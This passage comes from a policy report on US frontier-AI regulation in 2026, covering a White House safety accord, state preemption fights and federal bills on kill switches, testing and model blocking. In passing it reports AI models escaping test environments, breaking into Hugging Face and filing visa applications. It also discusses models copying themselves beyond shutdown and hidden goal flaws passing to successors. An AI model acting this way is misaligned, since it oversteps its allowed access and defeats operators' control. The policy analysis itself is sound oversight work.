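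This disagreement is more about process than about whether the government should ever stop a model. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

### The September order and the White House accord

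Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, which turned attention to incidents that the June order had not addressed. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology leaders had lunch with Trump at the White House on September 29 to discuss AI risks. Two documents came out that day.

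One was an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order leaves existing laws unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, and it does not regulate any model.

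The other was the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Later lists name Musk's company as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
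- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers loss of control and applies from training onward. It also goes further than the state laws on auditing. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the accord's auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work.

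Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and Amazon's report had reportedly set off the export controls in June. No Chinese developer signed either. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon may matter less than it seems if the six signatories build most of the riskiest models, but the accord does not cover models built by companies that did not sign.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vance likewise praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

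### The task force and incident reports

After the September order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should deal with AI.

That week the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and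 other problems.

Such a system could catch incidents that fall below the states' reporting thresholds, as the visa applications probably did. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its meeting, so the warning has no stated deadline or penalty. A company that waited three months to report would not clearly have broken any federal rule. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, which will cover "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

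### The December and January deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published a timetable that the task force and the six companies had agreed on (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
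| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. The dates also fall a year before Illinois's first audit requirement takes effect, but the companies have no deadline for completing an audit. The board meeting commitment is weaker than the rest, because a company that only aims to hold one can miss the date without breaking its promise. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could find that weak controls were working as designed.

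### For and against voluntary commitments

Speed is the best argument for the administration's approach. The accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was signed, while Illinois's audit duty will start about a year and a half after enactment. Companies can also agree to controls on training and internal testing without first settling whether the law covers that stage, which is still disputed in Europe. BGR considered the voluntary framework in the June order a workable starting point. The Congressional Research Service thought early access might help agencies find weaknesses and routes for abuse sooner, and might bring participating companies closer cooperation on security.

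It also identified the main weakness of voluntary review, which leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. Gathering sensitive details about models in one place could also attract hackers. The government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had some of these limits, since they did not include every frontier developer or require public results.

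After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". In remarks the institute published, Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The uneven record of the voluntary Seoul commitments supports this view.

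The administration could use an export order, like the one it issued against Anthropic in June, to put pressure on a company that breaks its commitments. But such an order is a crude way to enforce a promise to hire an auditor, and officials have not said they would use one for that. They could also use one against a company that had kept all its promises.

State law offers a more predictable way to enforce the accord. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. If a developer writes the accord's controls and audits into its framework and then skips an audit, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could avoid this by leaving the accord's promises out of its framework, and enforcement is possible only while the state laws remain in force.

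## The attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace or cancel the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The White House, Republican lawmakers and much of the technology industry have urged it to do so since 2025, but it had not by early December 2026. The first proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI and created no federal safety rules to replace theirs. A bill introduced in July 2026 would write most of the state requirements into federal law and add to them.

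### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which had passed yet. Members of both parties opposed it, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025), and the Senate Commerce Committee tried a softer version that put conditions on federal funding. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

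Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed, and Trump turned to an executive order.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs agencies to use powers they already have:

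- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- Commerce must deny states on that list some federal broadband money (the part not spent on building networks), and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
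- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The order mainly targeted laws against discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado's was the only state law it named. But parts of it could also affect the catastrophic-risk laws. The Commerce list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure and reporting requirements. An FCC standard would compete directly with SB 53. The order also directed officials drafting a federal law to leave certain subjects to the states, including child safety and data centers but not catastrophic risk.

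Agencies have carried out little of this. The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that Commerce and the FTC both missed their March 11 deadlines. Commerce had still not published its list in late June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The delay also held up the order's funding penalty, which depends on the list, and the FCC's deadline, which starts only when the list appears. The list may still include RAISE. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked Commerce in February to include it, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported.

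On July 1, the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even if EPIC is wrong, the FTC's theory fits the catastrophic-risk laws poorly, because a company can publish a safety framework without changing any of its model's answers.

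The White House sent Congress its own recommendations on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and for preemption of state laws that regulate AI development, which would include all three frontier laws. According to DLA Piper (2026), the recommendations also listed national security concerns about frontier models as a subject for federal legislation. The document was four pages long and, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* stressed, not binding. Illinois enacted SB 315 less than four months later.

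### Lawsuits over state AI laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. RAISE and SB 315 have not taken effect yet, and some of the companies with the most to lose from these laws, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have supported at least one of them.

xAI sued on April 9 to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described the intervention as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled, so the case did not show how far courts would accept the administration's arguments.

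Another xAI lawsuit matters more for frontier laws. It challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), the judge still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. The case is now before an appeals court.

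The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, because that law lets companies redact trade secrets. The free-speech argument applies more easily, because a safety framework contains a company's opinions about which risks are serious and how to handle them. A court might be more reluctant to compel opinions than facts about a dataset. But the state has a stronger reason to demand information about mass-casualty risks than about datasets.

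Opponents could also argue that the laws unduly burden commerce between states. Andreessen Horowitz makes this argument against some state AI proposals in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The firm acknowledges that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine the argument relies on.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. The override would then have expired unless Congress renewed it.

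Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to a document from Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would help enforce the new federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

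Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

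### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

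| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
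| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside organization assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The bill's middle tier would cover companies that the state laws do not. A startup with $30 million in annual revenue that spends $500 million a year on AI would have to publish a framework under the bill, but not in California. Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and a modest AI budget has the full duties in California but might not have them under the bill.

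The bill is stricter than any of the state laws in several respects. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply with a framework that committed it to almost nothing. Developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

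The bill would require large developers to undergo an annual outside audit, copied closely from Illinois's, of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The organization would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce. These reviews would largely fix the weakness in Illinois's audits, which are easier to pass if a company promises little.

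In these assessments, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. But two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about a model that might speed up medical research but also has a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. The company would choose and pay its assessor, and the bill would protect the assessor from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. The assessor would still have some reason to be careful, because it could lose its license for approving models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

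These assessments could also start late. Very large developers would have a year to hire an assessor, starting when Commerce licensed the first organization with room for a client. If no organization qualified, developers would never have to hire one.

The July bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and any renewal would require a new finding.

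### What the bill would displace

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. This override has no expiry date, whereas the one in the June draft would have ended after three years.

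California might argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53's duties because they were in force before the federal law. The ban on *enforcing* such obligations and the sponsors' summary suggest that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too, but the text does not say so clearly.

The bill's timing is a more serious defect. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal safety framework, and Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. In the meantime, neither the state duties nor the federal ones would apply. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement took effect.

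The override would also leave states free to enforce laws that apply to businesses in general, protect children, or regulate people who use AI, and to set rules for their own purchases. The list of three subjects does not include whistleblower protections or bans on releasing dangerous models. California's protections for safety employees would therefore probably survive. Read literally, the bill would remove disclosure laws that the largest companies have come to accept, but might leave New York free to restore the release ban that Hochul had removed. A developer would surely argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

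### Is there a patchwork?

The usual case for preemption is that differing state laws raise costs. In his December order, Trump warned that 50 regulatory regimes would be especially hard on startups. xAI made a similar complaint when it sued Colorado, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026). The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, argued that complying with 50 frameworks would take extensive work even if some were lenient, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also say it would avoid a patchwork of state laws and spare smaller innovators from what Representative Scott Franklin called "unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

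This argument is reasonable for AI laws as a whole, though it can be overstated even there. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the AI laws states enacted that year dealt with specific harms and that only 26 placed broad duties on private companies.

For catastrophic risk, the argument is weak so far, because the three state laws share their thresholds and nearly all their definitions. Where they differ, a company can comply with all three by following the strictest rule. It can report every incident within 72 hours, publish one safety framework for the whole country and have one auditor check it. The laws don't apply to most startups.

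The state laws could still diverge. New York's new office can write regulations that California and Illinois don't share, and each additional state that legislates may add its own requirement. A federal standard would prevent this, but the risk of divergence is a better argument for passing a good federal law than for removing the state laws first.

A stronger argument for preemption is about who gets to decide. California, New York and Illinois contain about a fifth of the US population, yet their rules effectively govern models sold everywhere. People in Texas or Ohio did not elect the legislators who wrote those rules. Congress has good reason to set the rules, because the market is national and the danger would not stop at a state border.

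Supporters of the state laws answer that Congress has had years to act. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that federal legislation had stalled by June while states pressed ahead with their own, including rules to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act helps their case because it borrows its main definitions from state law and its compliance audit from Illinois. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less state law to draw on.

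They also fear that a weak federal law would freeze protection at its current level. This objection was decisive against the moratorium, which had no safety rules, but the July bill would strengthen several of the existing duties. Protection could still freeze, because states could no longer fix problems in the three areas the bill covers. For example, California could not act on OpenAI's request for stronger rules during training if those rules required new incident reports. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only another act of Congress could bring those models under the law.

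### Campaign money

Both sides have funded political groups to influence elections. Leading the Future, which favors a single national AI policy, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025, the group chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target in his run for Congress. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

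Advocates also pressured lawmakers directly. In the week Trahan released the June draft, ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the House from January. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override only weaker state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. A floor would address Carson's objection to a federal ceiling. But it would provide much less of the uniformity that companies wanted from a federal law, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

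## Federal bills that would let the government block a model

The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure, with companies writing and publishing safety frameworks. CSIS saw an emerging consensus on this approach. But after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress began proposing bills that would let federal officials shut down a model or block its release. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

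In an earlier bill, from 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that a company could not deploy such a model without taking part and giving officials whatever they asked for, including code, training data and weights. The fine for deploying anyway was at least $1 million a day. Companies apparently did not have to pass the tests, so one might still have released a model that did badly. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation.

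### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would require companies to report incidents and build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). SB 1047 imposed a similar shutdown duty, but it did not let any official directly order a shutdown.

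Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

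The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the department that helps defend civilian networks, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The agency could update its coverage rules faster than Congress could amend a law, but members would vote on the power without knowing how many companies it would affect.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that escapes human control. A company needs to build and test that ability in advance, or it may find out during an emergency that some copies keep running. Even a tested kill switch would not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

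### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

Lieu's bill deals with models that have already become dangerous. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also let the government act before release. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill, based on terms Reuters obtained from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft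 would also override state AI laws.

The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This power would make the duty to take precautions easier to enforce than the one in SB 1047, under which California's attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a court that a developer had been careless.

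John Thune, the Republican majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, and a bill limited to those threats would not cover loss of control.

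On September 16, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, sent senators a letter with three main requests (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require companies to undergo independent evaluations, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. The Senate draft conflicted with the third request. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and an early December review of the serious frontier AI bills in Congress did not include their draft.

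### The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The first was Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced in July with Jay Obernolte. The second was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The third was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service).

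| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Approval before release | No license | No license, but models must meet federal safety standards | License required |
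| How the government can stop a model | An order blocking a dangerous model | An order blocking release, or an emergency order | Refusing approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The bills differ most in how they would treat a model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. In 2025, for example, several developers could not settle through testing whether their chatbots would help a novice make a dangerous virus. MONITOR would bar a developer from releasing such a model without approval. FRONTIER would allow the release unless the government had enough evidence to block it. Under SAFE, the result would depend on the standard, and the model would fail one that required developers to rule out such help.

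The July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SAFE seems to require less for an ordinary block, since Hashim and colleagues write that the secretary could stop the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that SAFE's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

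MONITOR would in effect give the Trump administration's informal approval of new models a legal basis. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the first request in the September letter. SAFE meets all three requests. It would also require testing before a company uses a model internally, whereas California requires companies to report on a new model only when they release it.

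SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company could seek compensation from the developer even if nobody had told the agent to attack. An ordinary negligence claim requires showing that the developer was careless, which is hard to prove when the evidence is in the developer's own records. How much SAFE would help victims depends on whether they would still have to prove carelessness.

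None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In Jacobs's announcement, Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. By contrast, the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced the main duties in the three state laws. Under the three bills, a state could still block a model that had federal approval. New York, for example, could bring back its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and apply it to a model licensed under MONITOR.

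### Government or private testers?

SAFE's sponsors want government employees to test models, while Trahan and Schiff would rely on private organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers and a private testing industry would have to start from scratch. But it also warns that a pre-release testing requirement is only as effective as the government's capacity to test. CAISI, the federal testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. If it fell behind, officials would have to delay releases or approve models they had barely examined.

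*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports private testers. It argues that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so the methods will have to be built quickly and then rebuilt. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes this system, also favored a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

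Competition will produce better tests only if verifiers gain by finding problems, but companies may prefer lenient verifiers. The government could revoke a bad verifier's license, but officials would need enough expertise to recognize a bad evaluation. So private testing would reduce the government's need for technical staff but not eliminate it.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits and data-sharing in the June draft that preceded FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators working inside a company, as they would under SAFE, could learn even more. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, but that would not stop a foreign intelligence service from targeting those employees.

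Schiff wrote in September that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that the law should require every company to have them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A monitor with an office at the company can watch training and internal tests as they happen, while an outside auditor who visits once a year has to rely on records.

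### Limits on AI that builds AI

SAFE has a provision on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces more capable models, which then do the next round of research. It would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build the models. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call SAFE the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

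Of all the provisions in these bills, this one most directly concerns loss of control. If a model with a hidden flaw in its goals does most of the work on its successor, it could pass the flaw on, and people who had not followed the research would have little chance of noticing. If growth is too fast, a developer might also finish a new model before anyone had properly tested the last one. In either case, an emergency shutdown order would not help much if officials didn't know anything was wrong.

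Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. CAISI could count the computing power that a company gives to automated research, much as existing laws rely on counts of the operations used in training. Measuring how fast capabilities grow requires an agreed scale, and a model might improve greatly at research while its scores on general tests barely change. But a company could stay within a limit on computing power and still make its models more capable by finding better algorithms.

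"Meaningful human oversight" is even harder to define. A rule that a person must approve every experiment would be easy to check but might achieve little if AI agents proposed thousands of experiments a day. It might be more useful to require people to approve a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run or changing the software that monitors the agents.

The provision would give CAISI a power but not require it to use that power. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the developer specifies the bounds, so the provision's effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject loose bounds. If it could not, the provision would have the same weakness as the safety frameworks under state law, in which companies choose their own limits.

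A separate House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would not limit companies, but CAISI would need much of the same information to set sensible limits under SAFE.

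### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show the court an imminent catastrophic risk.

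The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed letting a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. Anthropic's draft gave the verifier's finding less weight, because the department would have to make its own detailed case even if an evaluator had already reached the same conclusion.

The draft also required the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophic risk partly answers his objection, because a judge would have to assess the danger before considering an order. But if every other listed consideration counts against the order, the government would probably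 lose close cases.

Critics found other weaknesses in the draft. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. The draft would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

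Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER, but thought it had better provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

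### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers, and give the government power to block risky training. Because training comes before release, blocking it could prevent accidents during internal tests.

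Amodei, who opposed a general pause, also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If these waits were the only delay, a developer could still go through four to six generations of models a year. A fixed wait is easier to enforce than SAFE's limits on growth, because officials only need to check the date a company started using the model. But they would have to define "much stronger", and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements.

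David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer proposes rules for its own industry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which could help companies that are already ahead.

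But blocking powers and inside evaluators would burden those same companies most. Anthropic would have to let government testers watch its work and could lose months of sales if officials blocked a model. The rules would threaten competition more if they also covered small developers, or if an official with ties to one company could hold back a rival.

Anthropic's October draft is a better example of industry influence than Amodei's later plan. Its self-certified evaluators and high standard for blocking a model would have made regulation easier for every developer, including Anthropic, rather than burdening small competitors.

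### Due process

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the October draft showed that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Anthropic had reason to worry, because a government order in June had led it to take Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and the government never published its reasons. A law that gives officials broad power to block models could make such orders more common, and an administration could use them to punish a company it disliked.

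Requiring the government to go to court before blocking a model protects companies, but it may leave a dangerous model in use until a judge rules. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, so the delay need not be long. A harder problem would be giving a judge with no technical staff enough evidence to decide, particularly if the evidence came from classified tests.

The Senate draft would have let the government act first and the company challenge the decision afterwards. This is safer when a model is dangerous, but a company that wins in court may already have lost customers. The July version of FRONTIER reduced that risk by limiting a provisional order to 45 days. A time limit like this, together with published reasons and a fast appeal, would meet most of the due-process objection while still letting officials act in an emergency. SAFE's sponsors promise "strong government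 oversight and due process".

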